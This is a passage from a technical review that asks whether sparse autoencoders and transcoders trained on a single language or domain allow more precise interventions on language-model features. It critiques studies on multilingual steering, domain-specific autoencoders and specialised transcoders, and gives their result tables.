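This assumes that the model itself represents the two concepts separately. If it uses one direction for both templates and generics, no choice of training text for the transcoder can separate them. That must happen fairly often, given how many grammatical features Brinkmann and colleagues found to be shared between languages. A model may also lack the concept altogether. Sharma and Raman note that C++ and CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors, are sparse in most models' training data, and training a transcoder on more CUDA would not add concepts that the model never learned.

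### A German transcoder may have no feature for German

Narrow training changes which features are useful, and the feature for the language itself may be the first to go. In a German-only corpus, a feature for German text would be active on nearly every token. If its activation is always about $a$, the transcoder can produce the same output without it by changing the decoder bias:

$$b_{\text{dec}}' = b_{\text{dec}} + a\,d_{\text{German}}.$$

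The bias adds nothing to the sparsity penalty, whereas the feature adds $\lambda a$ on every token, or takes up one of the $k$ places in a TopK transcoder. Training should therefore favour the bias. Part of the language feature might survive, because real language features aren't perfectly constant. Those in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, for instance, were mostly inactive at the beginning of a passage. Still, a transcoder trained on one language seems a poor choice for controlling the output language. Any advantage it has should be in concepts within that language.

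A transcoder trained on one language or domain may also divide its concepts more finely than a general dictionary does. In feature splitting, a concept that had one feature in a smaller or broader dictionary is divided among several, such as one for templates in function definitions and another for templates in class definitions. This helps an editor who wants to change only one of these, but makes it harder to change templates in general. The rhyme "-ayed" posed the same problem because it was split between two features.

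Splitting can also leave gaps through feature absorption. Suppose the model writes one direction for templates and a perpendicular one for `vector`, a very common C++ template, both at strength 1. When both are present on a token, two separate features would add $2\lambda$ to the penalty. A single feature along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the token equally well with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and adds only about $1.41\lambda$. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by keeping the general template feature inactive on `vector`, and ablating that feature would then miss one of the most common cases. Narrow training could worsen the absorption that Paulo and colleagues found in transcoders, since `vector` is common enough in a C++ corpus to get its own feature.

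Fragmentation, as well as reconstruction error, might explain why ablating features in open Gemma transcoders had so little effect in the translation tests by Deng, Hu and colleagues. Those transcoders weren't specific to one language. If anything, a transcoder with the same number of features but trained on one language or domain would probably split concepts into smaller pieces, and its users would have to compare groups of features instead of single ones.

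### Judging a feature without other languages

A transcoder trained only on French will learn features for plurals, questions and numbers, because French text contains them. Someone looking only at French examples could easily label the plural feature "French plural", even if the model uses the same computation for German. The entropy score described earlier can't reveal this mistake if it is computed on the training text, because all of that text is French, so every feature scores 0.

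Running the finished transcoder on other languages helps, but a transcoder trained only on French may have features that wrongly activate on English. When the training text includes English, these activations raise the error because the feature adds its direction to the output where it doesn't belong, so training adjusts the encoder to prevent them. Without English in the training text, nothing discourages them. If a French feature's encoder vector happens to overlap with an English concept, the feature will fire on English text, and an edit meant for French will change English too. A researcher who sees this can't easily tell whether the model shares the concept between the languages or the encoder was never trained to distinguish them.

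Text outside the training domain is also hard to avoid. C++ files have English comments, requests for C++ code usually come in English, and a translation prompt contains at least two languages. Replacing the MLP layer with a C++ transcoder would expose every English token to the transcoder's errors, so researchers would do better to add the edit to the layer's true output instead.

Balanced training data, like that used by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, makes selectivity easier to judge. They argue that fair comparisons between languages require this balance. They don't claim that balanced CLTs give more precise edits, but establishing precision requires measuring selectivity.

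### Other ways to make the concept common

A balanced mixture of five languages can raise one language's share of the corpus from 1% to 20%, which makes its features 20 times more valuable to training. Training on that language alone would add only another factor of five, and would lose the contrast that a language-identity feature needs. With 50 languages, an equal share is only 2%, so nearly all of the benefit is gone. *Domain-specific SAEs* mentions that Anthropic, in concurrent work, mixed domain text into the standard corpus. This is more flexible, because the share can be as large as the target needs.

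Another option is a much wider general dictionary, which avoids every problem of narrow training except splitting but takes far more computation. By the rule of thumb above, if 1% of the corpus is Chinese, a general dictionary would need about 13 million features to match the reach of a Chinese-only dictionary with 131,072. According to a passage quoted in *Domain-specific SAEs*, finding all of a model's features this way would take more computation than training the model did. The post also includes a doubt from Lucius Bushnaq, one of its author's mentors, that a model has that many features, since its parameter count limits how many it can represent.

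Fine-tuning starts from a general dictionary and continues training it on text from the domain. Muhamed and colleagues developed a way to do this for autoencoders when little domain text is available. For physics, they began with 9,200 tokens from physics papers, then used a retrieval model to find 13.9 million tokens of similar passages in OpenWebText. They fine-tuned on those passages for 1,000 steps. An autoencoder trained repeatedly on the original sample instead did worse on physics text in a different format.

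Fine-tuning by the right amount is difficult. *Domain-specific SAEs* used 1 to 10 million tokens of textbooks per subject, and the encoder vectors hardly moved and the features kept their old meanings. Koriagin and colleagues fine-tuned on a billion tokens of United Nations debates, and the variance explained on general text fell from 71.9% to 51.5%. The two experiments used different models and autoencoders, so the amount of text may not be the only reason the results differ. But both outcomes are bad for someone editing the model, who would have either the same features as before or a dictionary that describes ordinary text much less well.

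Researchers can also change the loss instead of the corpus. Muhamed and colleagues tested a tilted loss, which gives extra weight to examples that the dictionary reconstructs badly:

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right).$$

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 3. With $t = 1$ the tilted loss is about 7.6, and the badly reconstructed example receives 99.9% of the weight in training. A rare concept can therefore strongly affect training if the dictionary reconstructs it badly enough. According to Muhamed and colleagues, the ordinary loss on domain text produces specialised features that allow fine control over interventions but can miss rare concepts, while the tilted loss covers more concepts but gives less control. Noisy or garbled text would also have a high loss, so a strong tilt could waste features on it.

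### Training on what the general dictionary missed

The most economical design leaves the general dictionary alone and trains a small one on its error. Koriagin and colleagues did this with autoencoders, and *Domain-specific SAEs* tested much the same idea. (The post calls the added dictionary a "specialized SAE", a name that Muhamed and colleagues use for a fine-tuned one.) For a transcoder, the equivalent would be to train a second transcoder $\text{TC}_{\text{new}}$ so that

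$$\text{TC}_{\text{new}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x),$$

and add the two outputs together. Koriagin and colleagues used only 1,024 additional features per domain and aimed for about five active ones per token, compared with 50 in the general autoencoder. Because the original features don't change, they can still describe other text, and researchers can add several domains at once. The added dictionary also has no decoder bias, so it can contribute only through active features.

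This design has a weakness for editing that wouldn't show up in reconstruction scores. Suppose the general dictionary contains the merged feature for templates and generics. On a template of strength 2, it reconstructs $(1.6, 0.8)$, leaving an error of $(0.4, -0.8)$, or $u_1 - u_2$. The added dictionary would learn this direction, templates minus generics. Its strongest examples would all be templates, so a researcher would reasonably label it "C++ templates". But ablating it would leave $(1.6, 0.8)$ in the output, an equal mixture of both concepts. Removing the full template signal, $(2, 0)$, requires ablating both the old and the new feature. The added features should work best for concepts that the general dictionary missed completely, because the error then contains the whole concept.

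*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a related design, training a sparse transcoder on the difference between a model's MLP computation before and after fine-tuning. Its case study is a model fine-tuned for reasoning. If the same method were applied to a model before and after extra training on D, a relatively rare programming language, the adapter would isolate what the model had newly learned about D, but not what it already knew.

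### Who has proposed it

No single paper seems to have introduced the idea of training a transcoder on one language to make interventions more precise. Different authors have proposed parts of it for different purposes.

The claim about precision came from work on autoencoders. Brinkmann and colleagues chose autoencoder features over neurons because interventions on neurons often affect unrelated concepts. Citing two earlier papers, they wrote that autoencoder features enable "more precise causal interventions". Muhamed and colleagues argued for narrow training data, and they also had interventions in mind, since they present their autoencoders as tools for "concept detection and control".

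For transcoders and programming languages, the closest proposal comes from Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026), in *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They wanted to correct a model's mistakes in translating Java into D. Existing methods for editing a model's knowledge change the weights of an MLP layer, and Xue and colleagues argue that polysemantic neurons make those changes imprecise. They therefore replace one MLP layer with a transcoder and edit its decoder. For each correction, they compute a change $\Delta W$ to the decoder matrix, but apply it only to the columns of features whose activation on the relevant prompt exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

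$$d_m' = d_m + \Delta W_m \quad \text{for every feature } m \text{ with } z_m > \tau.$$

Unlike the edits described earlier, this one is permanent. It changes what feature $m$ writes on every text where the feature is active, so the correction is confined to D only if the feature is active only on D. If a general dictionary used one feature for both D and C++, the correction would also affect C++, which narrow training is supposed to prevent. However, Xue and colleagues base their case for precision on the features being sparse and having one meaning each, not on training on a single language.

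*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) trains a transcoder on a small, selected set of prompts to remove particular concepts from generated images. The transcoder imitates a component that processes the text prompt in an image generator. The paper recommends the small set because collecting it is simple and takes few resources. It attributes imprecise removal to the standard $\ell_1$ penalty, which it says leaves no sharp boundary between features for different concepts, so an edit also affects unrelated concepts. It proposes a different training loss, which could be combined with any choice of corpus.

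## Tests of dictionaries trained for a language or domain

To test narrow training fairly, researchers would train two dictionaries on the same language model with equal numbers of features and training tokens, one using general text and the other using text from the target language or domain. They would then make the same edit with each dictionary and compare the side effects. The nearest published test is *Multilingual Steering by Design* (May 2026), which compares autoencoders trained on 21 languages with autoencoders trained only on English. This comparison can show whether including the target language in the training text helps, but not whether excluding other languages helps.

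### Multilingual and English-only autoencoders

The study trained JumpReLU autoencoders on the residual streams of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using Wikipedia text. The multilingual autoencoders got equal amounts of text in 21 languages, from English and Chinese to Maltese and Tibetan. The English-only ones had the same width and number of training steps. The paper gives the training data as 2.1 billion tokens, but 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens come to about 123 million. The smaller total would give the multilingual autoencoders just under 6 million tokens per language.

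For each target language, the study subtracted the features' average activations on the other languages from their average activations on the target, $w = \bar{z}_+ - \bar{z}_-$. Steering adds $\alpha w$ to the feature activations, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. Because the decoder is linear, this simplifies to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}\,w, \qquad W_{\text{dec}}\,w = \bar{\hat{h}}_+ - \bar{\hat{h}}_-,$$

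where $h$ is the residual-stream vector and $\hat{h}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The edit therefore adds one fixed vector, the difference between two average reconstructions. With a perfect autoencoder, this would be the ordinary difference-in-means vector, regardless of the training text. Multilingual training could improve steering simply by reducing the error on other languages, without giving any concept a cleaner feature. The steering results don't include the ordinary vector, so they can't show whether either autoencoder improves on it.

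The main test was translation from English. The model received a translation prompt in one language, such as German, while the steering vector pushed its output towards another, such as Arabic. The results are averages over all 380 such pairs of the 20 non-English languages. Accuracy is the share of outputs that fastText identified as the steered language. SpBLEU is a version of BLEU suited to many scripts, and COMET uses a neural network to score how well a translation preserves the meaning.

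| Model and layer | Multilingual: accuracy, SpBLEU, COMET | English-only: accuracy, SpBLEU, COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.4%, 24.8, 73.6 | 52.2%, 24.9, 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24.3%, 19.7, 58.2 | 21.7%, 18.9, 55.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 32 | 17.1%, 15.9, 47.4 | 13.2%, 15.8, 46.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58.2%, 16.1, 66.3 | 62.1%, 12.2, 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 57.0%, 22.5, 73.3 | 60.9%, 21.0, 71.6 |
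| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 24.1%, 23.4, 68.7 | 21.3%, 22.4, 62.8 |

In Gemma, multilingual training raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points and left translation quality about the same or slightly better. The choice of layer had a much larger effect, since moving from layer 14 to layer 23 lowered accuracy by 30 points with either kind of autoencoder.

At layers 13 and 15, steering with the English-only autoencoders made Llama produce the intended language more often, but the translations were worse. A stronger edit would have the same effect. The study used one value of $\alpha$ per model (5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma) instead of matching the edits by their effect, so these results can't show which direction is more precise.

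The quality scores are also hard to compare because they probably cover only outputs in the steered language. At layer 23 of Gemma, about 24% of the outputs were in that language, and the average SpBLEU was 19.7. If that average covered all outputs and those in other languages scored close to zero, the outputs in the steered language would have needed to average about 81. The unsteered model scored only 31 when translating into the language of its prompt.

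A second test, on summaries in five languages of 108 English articles, also gave inconsistent results. The multilingual autoencoder had higher accuracy than the English-only one at layer 14 of Gemma (48.3% to 42.9%) but much lower accuracy at layer 15 of Llama (30.5% to 44.5%). The paper concludes that multilingual autoencoders "consistently outperform" English-only ones on accuracy and quality in both models, but its results for Llama contradict this.

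The English-only autoencoders steered the models surprisingly well into 20 languages, despite having almost no training on them. This weakens the paper's argument that language-specific features may collapse entirely under English-only training. Such training could still cause problems for finer edits. The steering vector combines many features, so it can work if their average direction is good, but an edit to one grammatical construction might depend on a single feature.

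The study also tested Llama Scope, an open collection of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and found that steering with it almost never changed the output language. The paper suggests that the causes are English-heavy training data and the autoencoders' design. Training on English can't be the main reason, since the study's own English-only autoencoders reached 62% accuracy on the same model. Wong and colleagues appear to have used the same open autoencoders for LangFIR, which steered this model well, so the study's fixed steering strength may partly explain the poor result.

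### Choosing the layer in advance

Since the layer matters so much, the study also proposes a way to choose it without any steering experiments. For each language $i$, it computes the difference-in-means vector $v_i$ between that language and all the others, using the raw residual stream. It then calculates the correlation between every pair of these vectors and the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the resulting table of correlations. The "multilinguality" of a layer is the share of the largest eigenvalue, and "separability" is the remainder:

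$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad s = 1 - f.$$

The rule selects layers where the two are about equal, so $f \approx 0.5$. These were layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and around layers 13 to 15 in Llama.

A high $f$ means that one contrast between languages dominates the layer. The paper instead interprets it as a sign that the languages share a common direction. But the vectors can't all point the same way, because each measures how a language differs from the others, so a weighted sum of them, with all weights positive, is zero. For example, if two of four languages have the vector $(1,0)$ and the other two have $(-1,0)$, then $f = 1$, the highest possible value, although the languages form two opposed groups.

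The rule could still be useful for finding layers, whatever $f$ measures. Layer 14 was clearly the best of the five tested in Gemma, and layers 13 and 15 had the best balance of accuracy and quality in Llama. But layer 23 did only slightly better than layer 32, which the rule didn't select. The study tested five layers per model, so there may be better ones among the rest.

### A second autoencoder for the first one's errors

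Koriagin and colleagues (July 2025) compared a general autoencoder with the combination described earlier, in which a small second autoencoder predicts the first one's error on domain text and the two outputs are added together. The second autoencoder resembles a transcoder in that its input is the activation $x$ but its target is the error $x - \hat{x}$. The researchers trained it on a billion tokens for each of three domains (chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates) and tested it with their own autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B and with one from Llama Scope.

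| Domain and model | Variance explained, before and after | Cross-entropy loss, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen | 57.1%, 71.6% | 0.935, 0.767 |
| Chemistry, Llama | 55.1%, 70.2% | 1.208, 0.995 |
| Russian, Qwen | 45.5%, 72.5% | 4.716, 2.060 |
| Russian, Llama | 65.7%, 71.3% | 2.538, 2.411 |
| UN debates, Qwen | 69.3%, 77.4% | 2.464, 2.279 |
| UN debates, Llama | 66.8%, 75.6% | 2.350, 2.240 |

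The paper describes the loss as the change caused by inserting the reconstruction, but the values look like the model's total loss. If so, each value includes the loss the model would have without any autoencoder, and readers can't tell from the table how much of the added loss the second autoencoder removed.

The gain was largest where the general autoencoder had performed worst. In further tests on Qwen, variance explained rose from 34.8% to 69.5% on Japanese and from 55.9% to 73.3% on German. Anyone editing a model should therefore check how well a general dictionary reconstructs the target language before training a new one.

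With enough training, adding a second autoencoder changed the variance explained on general text by less than half a percentage point. But with fewer than 100 million tokens of domain text, adding one could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%. A rare programming language might not have 100 million tokens of text.

Koriagin and colleagues also tried other ways to adapt the Qwen autoencoder. These are the results for Russian.

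| Method | Variance explained, Russian | Active features, Russian | Variance explained, general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 45.5% | 57 | 72.0% |
| Second autoencoder trained on errors | 72.5% | 62 | 71.9% |
| New features within the original autoencoder | 74.1% | 71 | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning all features | 82.9% | 50 | 51.7% |

Fine-tuning comes closest to training a dictionary on one language. The fine-tuned dictionary reconstructed Russian best by a wide margin, with the fewest active features. It kept the original width but was trained on a billion more tokens. Its large loss on general text may be acceptable to someone who edits only Russian and leaves the reconstruction error in place, if the Russian features don't become active on English.

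The experiment lacks one useful control, a second autoencoder trained on the errors from general text. It would show how much of the gain came from extra features and training, and how much from the choice of text. But the improvement on Russian is so large that a few extra features from general text are unlikely to explain it.

Koriagin and colleagues also argue that the added features are new, because their directions have low cosine similarity to the original ones. For example, the original feature closest to "chemical and thermal stability" concerned durability. But training on errors tends to produce dissimilar directions even when the original dictionary already contains part of the concept. In the earlier example of C++ templates and Java generics, the merged feature and the error it left on templates have a cosine similarity of zero, although an editor would need both to remove the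 template signal. Koriagin and colleagues didn't run the intervention needed to test whether the original features already contain part of the added concepts.

### Autoencoders trained only on clinical text

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained autoencoders from scratch on a single domain. They trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The dictionaries ranged from about 16,000 to a million features. O'Neill and colleagues compared them with Gemma Scope, Google's general autoencoders for the same models.

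At equal sparsity, the clinical autoencoders explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance. Replacing the real activations with their reconstructions also harmed the model's predictions less. A linear map could predict less of their error from the activations, which O'Neill and colleagues take as a sign that fewer features were missing. The clinical features included infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear. The paper's examples of Gemma Scope features on the same text included the word "often", forms of the verb "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

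The capacity argument predicts this result, but the dictionaries differ in more than subject matter. O'Neill and colleagues didn't train a general autoencoder with their own method. Gemma Scope differs in its training procedure and amount of data as well as its text, and the interpretability scores seem to compare a clinical dictionary of about 65,000 features with a general one of about 32,000.

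The clinical text is also very uniform. About 94% of the examples come from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions, and O'Neill and colleagues put everything into the same format. Some of the advantage may therefore come from learning what an exam question looks like. Training and the interpretability tests each used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, so nearly all the test text must have been in the training set. A better test would use doctors' notes or medical research articles that the autoencoder had never processed.

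*Resurrecting the Salmon* states in its discussion that steering experiments confirmed "more precise and effective control". But it reports no steering method, measurements or results, so it provides no evidence for that claim.

O'Neill and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Kissane and others in which autoencoders trained on chat data had features for refusing requests, but those trained on ordinary pretraining text did not. If this holds more widely, the training text can determine whether an autoencoder has the feature that an intervention needs.

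### An edit with a specialised autoencoder

The most relevant intervention is an older one from 2024, in which Muhamed and colleagues used general and specialised autoencoders to remove gender from a classifier meant to predict people's professions. The classifier worked on the activations of Pythia 70M, a very small language model. All the professors in its training biographies were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

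The general autoencoders covered the MLP output, attention output and residual stream of every layer, with 32,768 features each. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned them on 8 million tokens of text similar to five sample biographies. They then tried ablating between 1 and 200 of the features that contributed most to predicting gender, and chose the number that gave the best accuracy on profession. In a second version, they kept only the first 4,096 features of each general autoencoder and fine-tuned that smaller dictionary in the same way.

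The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set. For gender, 50% is chance and means that the edit worked. The last column shows profession accuracy for the worst of the four groups.

| Autoencoders | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| General | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 features | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
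| Specialised, cut to 4,096 features | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |

At full width, the two edits removed gender almost equally well, so their side effects can be compared almost directly. The specialised autoencoders kept accuracy on profession slightly higher overall and 12.5 percentage points higher in the worst group. Ablating neurons did much worse than either edit, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.5%.

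The advantage nearly disappeared when Muhamed and colleagues retrained the classifier after the edit. Worst-group accuracy then reached 89.0% with the general autoencoders and 89.5% with the specialised ones. The general autoencoders were not trained on an additional 8 million tokens of ordinary text, so part of the original gap may come from the specialised ones' extra training.

With the smaller dictionaries, the gap in the worst group grew to 30 points, and it remained after retraining (57.1% against 88.5%). This agrees with the prediction that specialised training helps most when features are scarce. But the comparison exaggerates the effect. Cutting seven-eighths of the features from a finished dictionary leaves gaps in what it can represent, and only the specialised version was trained afterwards to fill them. A general dictionary trained with 4,096 features from the start would probably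 have done better.

Muhamed and colleagues used a better control in their physics experiment. Starting from the same general autoencoder for Gemma 2B, they fine-tuned one version on passages related to physics and the control on all of OpenWebText. At equal sparsity, the physics version preserved the model's predictions on physics text better, on average over three training runs. Its features also promoted a larger share of the rare words in physics papers. With the ordinary training loss, however, they were no easier to describe than the control's features. The physics experiment included no intervention, so only the experiment with the weaker control tested editing.

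### Transcoders in specialised settings

In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on very narrow data, 60 million tokens from an atlas of heart cells. Their language model, C2S-Pythia-410M, takes a list of a cell's genes, ordered by activity, and predicts the cell's type. They trained one transcoder with 8,192 features for each MLP layer.

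Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the layers raised it to 12.67. By that measure, the transcoders recovered about 79% of the layers' contribution. The increase of 2.15 is still large, because it reduces the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of about 8.6. Of 20 features sampled at random from layer 12, seven responded to a particular gene or gene family. For a cell from the lining of an artery, the researchers traced the prediction partly to features for three genes known to matter in such cells.

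These results provide little evidence about the effect of specialised training data, because the language model is specialised too. It was trained on the gene lists of 57 million human and mouse cells, along with summaries of biology papers, so almost any transcoder trained on its usual input should find gene features. Isolating the effect of the data would require keeping the model fixed and changing only the transcoder's training text. Hosokawa and colleagues could do this by training a second set of transcoders on cells from many organs and comparing both sets on heart cells. They note that other datasets might reveal more general features, but they didn't make this comparison or change any features.

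Among the transcoder studies in this literature, the one by Zhao and colleagues comes closest to testing training for a particular domain. It compared transcoders for the same model with and without extra training on chatbot conversations, and the extra training brought no consistent gain. Paulo and colleagues compared transcoders with autoencoders trained on the same text, so their results don't show whether the choice of text matters.

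Two arXiv searches on domain-specific training and one on languages found no study that compared a general transcoder with one trained on a single language or domain in the same model. Such a study may exist, because the searches did not target code, medicine or mathematics separately or cover work published outside arXiv.

The table lists the experiments, starting with those that included an intervention.

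| Study | Dictionary | Training data | Comparison | Width and tokens matched | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multilingual Steering by Design* | Residual-stream autoencoders, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | Wikipedia in 21 languages | English-only autoencoders | Both | Steering the output language | Small gain in Gemma, mixed results in Llama |
| Muhamed and colleagues, biographies | Autoencoders for all components, Pythia 70M | General text, then 8 million tokens similar to biographies | The same autoencoders before fine-tuning | Width only | Ablating gender features | Worst-group accuracy of 88.5% against 76.0%, but 89.5% against 89.0% after retraining |
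| Muhamed and colleagues, physics | Residual-stream autoencoder, Gemma 2B | General text, then passages related to physics | The same autoencoder fine-tuned on general text | Width, and apparently tokens | None | Better reconstruction of physics text |
| Koriagin and colleagues | Residual-stream autoencoder plus 1,024 features, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry, UN debates or one language | The general autoencoder alone | Neither | None | Better reconstruction in the domain, almost no change elsewhere |
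| O'Neill and colleagues | Residual-stream autoencoders, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Clinical questions and answers | Gemma Scope | Width only, and not in every test | None reported | About 15 to 20% more variance explained |
| Zhao and colleagues | MLP transcoders, Llama 3.1 8B | Web text, then chatbot conversations | The same transcoders before the extra training | Width only | None | No consistent gain in detecting faulty reasoning |
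| Hosokawa and colleagues | MLP transcoders, C2S-Pythia-410M | Gene lists from heart cells | No other dictionary | Not applicable | None | 7 of 20 sampled features matched a gene or gene family |
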